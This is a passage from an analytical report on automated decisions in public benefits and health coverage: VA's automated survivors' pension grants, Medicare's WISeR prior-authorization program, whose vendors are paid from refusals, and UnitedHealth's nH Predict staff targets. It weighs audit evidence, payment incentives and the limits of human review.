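A narrow checklist also makes an accuracy target easier to meet. During the burial review, staff told VA OIG that VBA expected its pension automation to match national accuracy goals. Under those goals, 93 percent accuracy counted as fully successful in 2024. If a legally inadequate list of evidence had counted as an error, the survivors' system would have scored close to zero. There is no evidence that anyone shortened the checklist for this reason.

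As early as April 2020, a VBA analyst used the department's defect-tracking system to report that automated decisions listed only the death certificate and left out the other evidence. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report the same month without changing anything. It reasoned that the decision listed the death certificate and the letter would list the application, so together they met the legal requirement. The law does allow some of the information to appear in either document. But the letters used vague descriptions such as "The application", without the form number and date the manual required, and often neither document listed the evidence that a claimant was the veteran's spouse.

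Faults seem to have been harder to fix than to find. The service could write new rules but needed VA's separate technology office to program them, and that office also had requests from other departments. In the burial system, staff identified a fault in the letters in August 2022, yet about 4,700 of the claims that VA OIG later reviewed still had it. Deciding that a reported defect was not a defect avoided the wait for programming. It is unknown whether that influenced anyone in April 2020.

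The errors also continued after the review. VA OIG looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar problems. Staff had agreed with its main findings in spring 2025, but in its formal reply in March 2026, VA still maintained that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". VA also promised to revise the checklist and to improve the decisions and letters by the end of October, after moving to a new platform. On July 8, 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation about the checklist as implemented, but left open its recommendation that VA make the decisions and letters comply with the law.

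### What Congress asked for, and what VA disclosed

The PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required VA to give Congress a plan for modernizing its benefits technology. The plan had to describe how VA would incorporate several principles: automation "should not be end-to-end", claims processors should continue to make the decisions that grant benefits, and automation should not weaken VA's duty to notify claimants. According to Thomas, the same part of the law encouraged tools that support human decisions.

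VA sent its plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. It did not disclose in either document that software was granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

Before the law passed, VA's lawyers considered whether its principles would prevent VA from paying certain survivors automatically. On August 3, 2022, they advised that the principles would not, because Congress had written "should" and "should not", which made them aspirational. VA had also made some automated grants since 2014 under a different provision, using a process that Congress wrote into law. This is a reasonable defense of the automation itself, but it does little to excuse the omission. Even on the lawyers' reading, VA had to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, and it could hardly do so for survivors' claims without mentioning that the existing system departed from one of them.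 Other laws have stricter requirements for human review.

Officials' public assurances left the same gap. Robert Orifici, VA's deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*. Margarita Devlin, the acting head of VBA, told another House hearing that no AI in VA's systems denies a claim, according to MeriTalk. The survivors' system contradicts neither statement, because it handles a different kind of claim, uses fixed rules and only grants claims. But a member of Congress who heard both statements could easily conclude that a person approves every benefit.

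### What pressure for speed does to human checks

The automation started years before VA's recent drive for speed, so that drive cannot explain why the survivors' checklist was narrow. But it does affect the obvious remedy of having people check more, because they also have targets to meet.

VA counts a disability claim as part of its backlog after 125 days. The backlog fell from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to around 70,000 by August 2026, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*. The War Horse, a news organization that covers the military, reported in May 2026 that the average wait had dropped from about five months to under three since the start of 2025. Doug Collins, the VA secretary, wants every claim done in 30 to 40 days. Devlin testified that VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year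 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Automation explains only part of the improvement, because VBA also hired thousands of claims processors before 2025 and has since required up to 25 hours of overtime a month.

VBA promised its staff a day off and ten days of telework if they reduced the backlog to 64,000 claims, but they narrowly missed that target. Employees who miss production targets can end up on an improvement plan that may lead to dismissal. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to "just click approve" when the AI rates a claim as good. The caseworker in the model had the same incentive.

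At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against VBA's decisions, VA raised the quota for top attorneys from three draft decisions a week to four. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each case from about 13 hours to 10, and a file can contain thousands of pages. In a survey of the Board's attorneys, 97 percent of respondents said the new quotas made errors more likely, and 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. Their union commissioned the survey during a legal dispute with VA, and it measured opinions rather than error rates. One attorney told NOTUS that colleagues now send a case back as soon as they find one mistake and leave any others for someone else.

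VA replies that accuracy has gone up. It says about 83 percent of disability claims are free of errors, up from about 79 percent when the backlog peaked in 2024. For individual medical issues, the figure was about 94 percent in May 2026, a two-year high but below the 98 percent target that VA has missed for more than a decade. Devlin has also testified that the share of decisions appealed has stayed around 11 percent. But these figures come from VA's internal reviews. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits at VA OIG, told NOTUS that those reviews use a limited checklist and that her office finds more errors. The complaint about survivors' claims therefore also applies to some human decisions.

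A person may also approve decisions with almost no checking. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee in Philadelphia who gave final authorization to about 85,300 disability claims in three years, spending an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes nationally. VA OIG found at least one error in 27 of the 32 decisions it sampled. A regional director had warned the office that nobody could do the job properly at that speed, but local managers defended the arrangement. The employee supplied more than 35 percent of the office's annual target for completed claims, and that target was part of the executive director's performance standards. The employee also passed VBA's quality reviews, which covered less than 1 percent of the work.

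### The separate tool for disability claims

Much of the recent controversy concerns a different system, Automated Decision Support. The War Horse describes it as one of VA's AI programs and part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It searches a veteran's records for relevant evidence and compiles a summary sheet, and a claims processor then decides the disability rating. A former VA official told the outlet that gathering and understanding the evidence and notifying the veteran used to take about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, so the tool could save a lot of time even if a person makes every decision.

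VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version of the software that handled high blood pressure claims. Its summaries left out some blood pressure readings and medications and got other readings wrong. VA OIG also found that 16 of 60 decisions (27 percent) were inaccurate. It attributed these errors mainly to instructions that differed from VBA's manual, so the error rate doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

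VBA's reviewers had reported 100 percent accuracy for summary sheets that VA OIG found deficient. Internal documents had recorded problems since January 2022, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. One official acknowledged that the original reviewers may have been the wrong people because they had no expertise in automation. VBA had reviewed the quality of only three of the 183 decisions made with the tool's help, and found no errors in those three.

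Each summary included an instruction for the claims processor to check all the evidence by hand. A processor who followed it would catch the omissions but lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Jason Anderson, a former processor, told The War Horse that the tool was "hit or miss" and that it helped him complete more claims, although he often had to find what it had missed. VA said it had made several improvements since the audit, and VA OIG accepted its progress in December 2025. VA has indefinitely paused a proposed tool that would go further and recommend a rating.

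Complaints have continued. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that claims technology was producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that VA employees said an automated claims-review tool made mistakes that could delay benefits or lead to wrong denials. A record missed by this tool can cost a veteran money, whereas the survivors' system sends a person any claim it cannot grant.

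### Was the delegation excessive?

For the survivors' claims, the evidence of poor checking is much stronger than the evidence that people should have made the decisions. VA OIG did not sample comparable claims decided by staff, so nobody knows whether staff would have done better than the payment error rate of roughly 5 percent. Elsewhere in VBA, VA OIG estimated that claims processors in 2024 made at least one error in about 34 percent of cases involving cuts to disability benefits. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) looked at cases in which staff had overruled software prompts, and found that 37 percent of about 26,600 overrides in two categories were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. These are different tasks with different definitions of error, but the results give little reason to assume that adding a person would have made the grants more accurate.

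A final human check would have been affordable. Checking all 8,100 grants would have taken about 2,800 hours at 21 minutes each, the national average for authorizing a disability claim. That is roughly one and a half full-time employees, while payment errors came to at least $2.7 million in the same year. But the check would have helped only if those employees opened the files, and every family would have waited longer, including the great majority whose grants were correct.

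Because the software follows fixed rules, VBA has a better option. It could apply the full checklist to a small sample after every software change, correct the letter template once, and send staff any claim in which the cause of death does not match a condition VA has already accepted. The pulmonary hypertension claim would then have gone to someone who could request a medical opinion, while straightforward claims would still take days. VA did delegate too much on claims like that one. Scott Hope of the charity Disabled American Veterans, who supports automation for rule-based claims, told Nieberg that relying on it would make people complacent and that resources for checking would have to grow with the number of automated decisions.

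Showing that the software is accurate does not settle whether it should approve benefits at all when Congress has said that people should. VA could have made a respectable case for automatic grants in the plan it sent to Congress. Such grants get money to bereaved families quickly, and a person still handles every claim the system cannot approve.

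## Medicare's WISeR program: vendors paid from the care they do not approve

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing a program called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in six states. CMS runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. Under WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Unlike the VA's survivors' system, which can only grant claims, WISeR can also lead to denials, and the companies earn money only when payment is denied.

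WISeR uses contingent payment, which means a vendor's income depends on results, in this case money saved. CMS has published the payment formula, so anyone can estimate what a vendor earns from a refusal, but it has not published how many refusals were wrong.

### How a request moves through the program

Prior authorization means that a doctor asks an insurer whether it will pay for a treatment before providing it. Private insurers use it widely. Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, mostly decides after the treatment whether to pay. Before WISeR, it required advance approval for only a few services, such as some outpatient procedures and recurring ambulance rides. Regional contractors (private insurers that process Medicare claims) handled those requests.

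WISeR extends the requirement to more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections near the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, artificial skin for wounds that heal poorly, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. Each state has one vendor, and the test will run until the end of 2031.

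CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets vendors use AI, machine learning or "algorithmic decision logic", so WISeR may combine learned models with fixed rules. The public knows little about what each vendor's software does. The software is allowed to approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The vendor normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

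After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment, but Medicare will then deny the claim, which the doctor or patient can appeal. Doctors may skip the advance request, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor risks not being paid for treatment already given.

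The rules therefore let vendors delegate approvals entirely to AI but require verification of refusals. This is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare some money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain. But the payment formula gives vendors a financial incentive to refuse care.

### What a refusal pays

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for each refusal:

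payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient receives the service, including most other items billed for the same day but not the patient's own share.
- The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. It stops vendors from earning money on savings that Medicare was already making.
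- The payment rate of 25 percent is the same for every service and state.
- The quality multiplier depends on a score that covers accuracy and timeliness. Vendors that get at least 85 percent of the available points receive full payment, those with 60 to 84 percent lose 5 percent of it, and those below 60 percent lose 10 percent.

If the doctor treated the patient without asking first, the vendor earns its share of the claim it refuses, calculated in the same way.

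CMS pays vendors nothing for an approval, or for a refusal they reverse after the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days. It withholds or takes back payment for a refusal if the claim succeeds on appeal. Refusing the same request again within the 120 days earns the vendor nothing extra. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes this as a single payment per patient and service, which gives vendors a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of every further review.

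The 120-day limit weakens that protection. Under the guide, a request for the same treatment counts as new after the limit expires, so the vendor can earn another payment by refusing it again. Approving the new request does not cancel the payment for the first refusal. If a vendor refuses a procedure in March, the doctor gives up, and the patient returns in August with better records and gets approval, the vendor keeps its fee for the March refusal even though Medicare pays for the procedure.

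Vendors may also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. If the doctor never sends the missing documents, the vendor can earn as much as it would for stopping an unnecessary operation. Savings from these refusals do not show that the patient didn't need the treatment, though CMS can fairly reply that Medicare has always required those documents.

### When it pays to refuse a valid request

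If we ignore the discount, a vendor with a good quality score earns $1,250 for a refusal that stands on a service with a $5,000 benchmark. With a 10 percent chance of reversal, the refusal earns $1,125 on average, while an approval earns nothing. The lowest possible quality score reduces that average to about $1,013.

Refusals also cost more to process. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clinician's review costs $100 and that every refused request comes back once, which costs another $150 for a second review and a conversation with the doctor. The vendor has to process the original request whatever it decides, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

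| Chance of reversal | Average payment for a refusal | Gain over an approval, after $250 in costs | Penalty per reversed refusal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,125 | $875 | $8,750 |
| 50% | $625 | $375 | $750 |
| 80% | $250 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing care stops being profitable for a vendor when the chance of reversal reaches 80 percent, or about 78 percent if the vendor has the lowest quality score. The current rules only take away the payment for a reversed refusal. To remove the incentive to refuse when reversals are rare, CMS would have to charge the vendor several times what it stood to earn.

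The vendor's incentive depends on the chance that its refusal of a particular request will be reversed. A doctor is more likely to contest a plainly wrong refusal, and more likely to win, but many doctors may not bother. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), House Democrats cited a government finding that 75 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, were overturned. If doctors contested half of the wrong refusals under WISeR and won three quarters of those challenges, the chance of reversal would be 37.5 percent. Only half of the refusals would lead to a second review, and a wrong refusal would still be worth about $606 more to the vendor than a correct approval.

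The incentive to refuse also depends on the price of the service and is concentrated in expensive treatments. With a benchmark of $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of reversal, a refusal brings in $225 and costs $250, so the vendor is better off approving.

The quality multiplier does little to change this. A vendor paid $1,250 for each of 2,500 refusals that stand would lose $312,500 by falling to the lowest score. It would make up the loss with about 410 additional refusals at that score, assuming each has a 10 percent chance of reversal. Once the score is below 60 percent, further mistakes do not reduce the multiplier.

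CMS can also go beyond the formula and withhold payments altogether or remove a vendor from the program. A company that hopes to keep the work until 2031 has good reason to avoid either. How much these powers deter vendors depends on whether CMS finds the errors and is willing to lose the only vendor in a state.

The vendor's clinicians may not share its incentive, because CMS's formula pays the company and a clinician on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from a refusal. But when a clinician notices that a refusal was a mistake, the company has to do the work of correcting it and also loses its $1,250 fee.

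### Why CMS pays this way

CMS's case for reviewing more treatments starts with doctors' incentives. Original Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor earns more by doing more, including procedures that patients don't need. The request for applications cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25 percent of US health spending. By a narrower estimate, Original Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Unnecessary treatment can also injure patients, so refusing it sometimes protects them as well as saving money.

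Earlier programs give CMS some evidence that prior authorization works. Medicare's spending on a group of outpatient services that includes eyelid surgery and vein treatment fell from $51 million to $35 million per half-year between late 2019 and late 2023, and CMS credits prior authorization with part of the decline. Lower spending alone does not show that the forgone treatments were unnecessary. The evidence on non-emergency ambulance rides is better because evaluators also examined patient outcomes and found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

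The evidence for AI is thinner, and CMS itself calls it "nascent". Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, reported that an automated tool could process 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures immediately. Patients would benefit if that meant fast approvals.

None of this evidence supports paying reviewers for refusals. Medicare's regional contractors ran the earlier programs, and CMS pays them according to what their reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. In fiscal year 2023, these contractors approved just under 75 percent of 207,000 requests for advance approval, and an audit put their accuracy at 99 percent, according to *Is WISeR Wise?*, an explainer from the consultancy PYA. Reviewers can evidently refuse many requests accurately without earning a share of the savings.

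Contingent payment appeals to an agency with a limited budget. Under a cost-based contract, CMS has to find more money whenever it wants more reviews, and the regional contractors check only a small percentage of claims before payment. WISeR vendors cover their own costs and are paid from the savings, so, as with Robodebt, the number of reviews no longer depends on how many reviewers the agency can afford. Companies evidently liked the terms, because 66 applied for six places, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights campaign group.

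Under cost-based payment, a contractor earns the same whatever it finds, so it has little reason to look hard for waste. CMS could instead pay a fixed fee for each decision, plus a bonus for accuracy in independent audits. The vendor would then have no financial reason to prefer refusing care, though it could still earn more by rushing its decisions.

When a vendor refuses to approve a $5,000 treatment, Medicare keeps $3,750 after paying the vendor, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. CMS and the vendor both gain financially from a wrong refusal that nobody contests. The patient loses the treatment and the doctor loses a fee, so CMS relies heavily on them to find the mistakes.

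CMS argues that its safeguards discourage wrong refusals. WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, clinicians review each refusal, CMS audits the decisions, and patients keep their right to appeal. CMS also requires vendors to stop reviewing requests from doctors who have submitted at least ten and had 90 percent of them approved. Vendors may lower that threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), a notice from the vendor in Washington State, sets it at 80 percent. Virtix gives up possible payments on as many as a fifth of those doctors' requests. This suggests that Virtix is not trying to refuse as much as it can, although the lower threshold also saves it the cost of reviewing many requests that would earn it nothing.

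### What the released records show

In January 2026, EFF asked CMS for records about WISeR, and in March it sued to get them. CMS has since handed over more than 1,800 pages. Cohen (2026) described the first batch for EFF in September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduced the second in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

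EFF found that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The regional contractors had refused about a quarter of requests in 2023. That comparison is suggestive but rough, because the contractors reviewed a different list of services. CMS chose the WISeR services partly because it suspected waste, so a higher refusal rate might be correct. Doctors who were new to the process may also have sent incomplete records. An incentive to refuse or faulty software would produce the same numbers.

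CMS was concerned about Virtix too. Hanson reported that in a March 17 letter to the company, CMS said it had received multiple complaints and referred to "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the program's guidance. According to EFF, CMS required the company to submit a corrective action plan.

Vendors also missed the three-day deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Approving a request takes work and earns a vendor nothing, so the formula gives it little reason to hire more people to approve valid requests quickly, beyond the 5 or 10 percent it could lose through a poor quality score. The payment for refusals does not directly explain the delays, because an unanswered request also earns nothing.

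Some vendors had trouble getting their decisions to doctors. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the vendor in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had not sent any decision letters. Some of the complaints about Virtix were about blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a compressed start and said they had not affected its clinical reviews.

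The program relies on doctors to contest mistakes, and a refusal letter has to explain the decision and how to challenge it. A doctor whose letter is missing or blank cannot tell whether to send another scan, correct a code or ask for a conversation. If fewer doctors contest refusals as a result, a wrong refusal is less likely to be reversed and becomes more profitable for the vendor.

The records include accounts of harm but don't show how common it was. In March 2026, doctors and their staff in Ohio used a feedback form to describe patients crying in pain while they waited for approval. People with complaints are more likely to fill in such a form. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The hospitals have a financial interest in fewer refusals,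 but the waiting times may still be accurate. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also includes doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials defended prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

### A deadline that favored approvals

CMS invited applications in June 2025 and announced the vendors on November 6, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The vendors then had eight weeks until the program started on January 1. On December 23, CMS issued a new version of its guide to reflect changes in the payment method.

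About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, warned CMS that its software would lack some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. It complained of changing requirements and too little time to test the system with doctors. Innovaccer said that because CMS would not move the start date, the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available", according to EFF.

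The deadline and the rule about clinicians can together explain the plan. The payment formula cannot, because Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals. Software was allowed to approve requests alone, but each refusal needed a clinician, so a vendor that was not ready to review requests properly could still approve them without breaking that rule. The lack of a review system in Ohio would have led to approvals, whereas in Robodebt a recipient's failure to answer led to a debt.

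That is a much better default for patients, but it defeats the purpose of the program, because Medicare would pay for the same treatments as before and doctors would have an extra form to send. This was over-delegation too, with taxpayers paying for wrong approvals.

It is unclear how long Innovaccer followed the plan, if it did so at all. Patients in Ohio evidently still had to wait despite the automatic approvals. CMS had given the company until February 5 to open its online portal, but the portal wasn't working by then. On February 20, CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. The threat would have meant little to Innovaccer if it was still approving everything, because vendors are paid from the care they do not approve. In March, one Ohio respondent reported waiting more than a month and a half for a request's tracking number, and in April Innovaccer had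 still not finished building or testing some features.

CMS could have avoided much of this by starting later or in one state. The services did not require a January launch, since CMS had deliberately chosen non-emergency treatments. Starting six vendors at once after so little preparation was a poor decision, regardless of how good their clinicians were.

### The missing error rate

It is harder to judge whether WISeR refuses too much, because the most important number, how many of the 20,000 refusals were mistakes, is missing. It could be a few hundred or many thousands. In their June letter, the House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program, and the records that EFF has described contain no estimate of how many refusals were wrong.

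Reversals are a poor measure of how many refusals were wrong. A vendor may reverse a correct refusal because the doctor has since sent the right document, and a wrong refusal is never reversed if the doctor gives up. The Medicare Advantage figures have the same problem. The House Democrats cite another government finding that 95 percent of appealed refusals for care after a hospital stay were overturned, but people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Refusals by those private insurers, including ones based on UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool, raise separate questions about incentives.

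Independent clinicians could check the refusals directly by reviewing a random sample of 400 refused requests without knowing what the vendor had decided. This would measure the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points. If each review cost $250, the check would cost only $100,000, as much as CMS would pay a vendor for 80 refusals at a $5,000 benchmark. A similar sample of approvals would show whether vendors were also approving unnecessary treatments.

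CMS says it regularly audits the vendors, so it may already have some of these results. It should publish them for each vendor and service, and separate refusals for missing documents from refusals on medical grounds. A vendor that earns more by refusing care needs more outside checking than a contractor that earns the same either way, even if their clinicians are equally careful.

### Congress and the courts

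Opponents in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop WISeR by cutting off its money. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding in September 2025, but the spending law of February 2026 left it out, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. The committee, under Republican control, approved another ban in June 2026, but that bill stalled.

In May, GAO concluded that CMS's notice launching WISeR was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before the program took effect. This gave opponents another way to challenge the program, because the act lets Congress cancel agency rules through a special procedure. GAO rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance, partly because the new reviews could change which claims Medicare pays. Its decision did not address whether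 the payment formula was a good idea.

Senator Ron Wyden then introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up, which left the program in place, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The temporary spending law that now funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Congress may therefore try again to stop the program in the next spending bill.

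EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) asks a federal court in California to order CMS to release records. It does not challenge WISeR itself, so the lawsuit will not stop the program.

CMS has said it may add vendors, regions and services. An internal planning document from June 2025 listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions. Waiting several weeks would be far more dangerous for some of these patients than for most patients in the current program. Under the same formula, vendors would also earn the most by refusing the most expensive treatments.

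## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: staff measured by how closely they follow the algorithm

WISeR's vendors earn a fee for each refusal that stands. Medicare Advantage insurers have a financial incentive to refuse care even without such a fee, because the government pays them a set amount per member and they save money on every day of care they do not cover. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after they leave the hospital. In 2022 and 2023, the company gave staff targets for keeping actual stays close to the estimates.

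Most of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT. Their 2023 series, a Pulitzer Prize finalist, draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth disputes their account of how it used the tool, and no court has decided who is right.

### How a prediction becomes a cut-off date

After a stroke or a broken hip, people often need weeks of nursing and therapy before they can manage at home. Original Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay if the patient needs skilled care. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides when that need ends. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays for its parent company and other insurers, including Humana. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024,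 according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. nH Predict compares these details with records of 6 million past patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. Because it bases its estimates on past cases, the tool is closer to a learned model than to a fixed rule like Robodebt's. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no studies of the tool's accuracy.

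According to STAT, managers told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. A training document told them to mention that date on their first visit and to discuss it again a day or two before a payment refusal. As the date approached, the case manager either asked for more days or recommended ending payment, and a naviHealth physician made the final decision. After a refusal, the patient could go home, appeal or pay the nursing home's bill.

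In 2019, the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of nursing home care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. It was a client of naviHealth, which UnitedHealth did not yet own. The timing alone proves little, since payment would also have ended around then if the prediction had been accurate. But the nursing home's notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

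A prediction that is right on average is a poor deadline, because many patients need longer than the average. Past stays also don't always reflect medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they cannot afford to stay. A tool trained on their records will predict short stays for similar patients.

### The 1 percent target

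Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022, case managers were supposed to keep stays within 3 percent of the number of days the tool predicted. For 2023, one case manager's performance goals set the limit at "<1% overall". The limit applied to all of a case manager's patients combined. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total, so one patient who needed six extra days would put the case manager over the limit unless the others left a total of five days early.

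The 2023 figure included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to the hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. The change may therefore have been less drastic than it looks. Counting short stays also created an odd incentive, because a patient who returned to the hospital after two days of a predicted 17 would improve the case manager's total by 15 days.

Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case does not show that naviHealth would fire someone for missing the target alone. Others said that managers asked whether employees who repeatedly requested longer stays needed retraining.

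naviHealth confirmed the target but described it as one of several measures, based on company-wide data. A spokesperson said that supervisors responded to a missed target by looking for the reasons, and did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees by it in isolation. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

The company-wide part of this defense matters because unusually long and short recoveries largely cancel out across hundreds of thousands of patients, so a 1 percent limit is reasonable if the predictions are right on average. Those differences cancel out less for one employee. In an invented example where the tool is right on average, a case manager handles 600 patients a year with an average predicted stay of 17 days, and the number of days they need varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8. If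 she gave every patient exactly the care they need, chance alone would put her over a 3 percent limit in about 6 percent of years and over a 1 percent limit in about 30 percent. In a single month with 50 patients, she would exceed the 1 percent limit about 44 percent of the time. The documents listed the target among an individual's goals, and a presentation to staff showed results month by month.

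### Why a correct override still costs the employee

To override the tool, a case manager has to ask for more days than it predicted, collect evidence and persuade a physician. If she succeeds, the patient gets the care, but the extra days count against the case manager even if they were all medically necessary.

With the standard numbers in Huang and colleagues' model, exposing an error was worth 7.5 to the worker. If a case manager expects each extension to lower her standing with her manager by that much, even a perfect check that takes no effort is worth nothing to her. The penalty applies only to longer stays. When the tool predicts 20 days and the patient is ready after 12, correcting the error improves her total. She therefore has much more reason to look for predictions that are too long than for those that are too short.

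The physician's review could make up for this, but only if the physician reads the file. In internal messages from 2021 seen by STAT, employees complained that naviHealth was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained reviewers to read all the documents. If the messages are accurate, this was over-delegation, because the company issued the refusal even after a clinician it paid to check the prediction had found the error.

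The arrangement also made it hard to say who was responsible. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision. Former employees said the physicians deferred to the algorithm, while the company says the algorithm does not make decisions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) cites the case as an example of responsibility spreading across developers, administrators and automated processes until nobody clearly has it.

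Strict targets can make a bad tool look accurate. If payment stops on the predicted day, most patients will leave around then, and the prediction will look correct in the records. To check the tool's accuracy, the insurer would have to ask clinicians who had not seen the predicted date, or follow the patients after they went home.

### The insurer's defense

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan care, and that medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*).

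Such estimates are useful. A family that knows the likely discharge date can install a ramp or arrange home care, and several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what patients needed. They objected to how managers applied it. There was also waste to cut, because for decades nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. In a 2022 paper, executives from UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent per episode of care, but the savings do not show that patients could do without the care they lost.

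The prediction can largely determine which patients are refused even if a physician signs every refusal. The defense would be stronger if the company had left its staff free to disagree with the prediction.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, contains data that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, supplied. The insurer initially refused 1.4 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

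These figures cover admissions, not decisions to end a stay, and they do not show how many refusals were wrong. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. One current and one former employee had told STAT that naviHealth used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. The Senate report relies on STAT's articles for its account of the staff targets, so it does not independently confirm them.

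### Why appeals correct so few refusals

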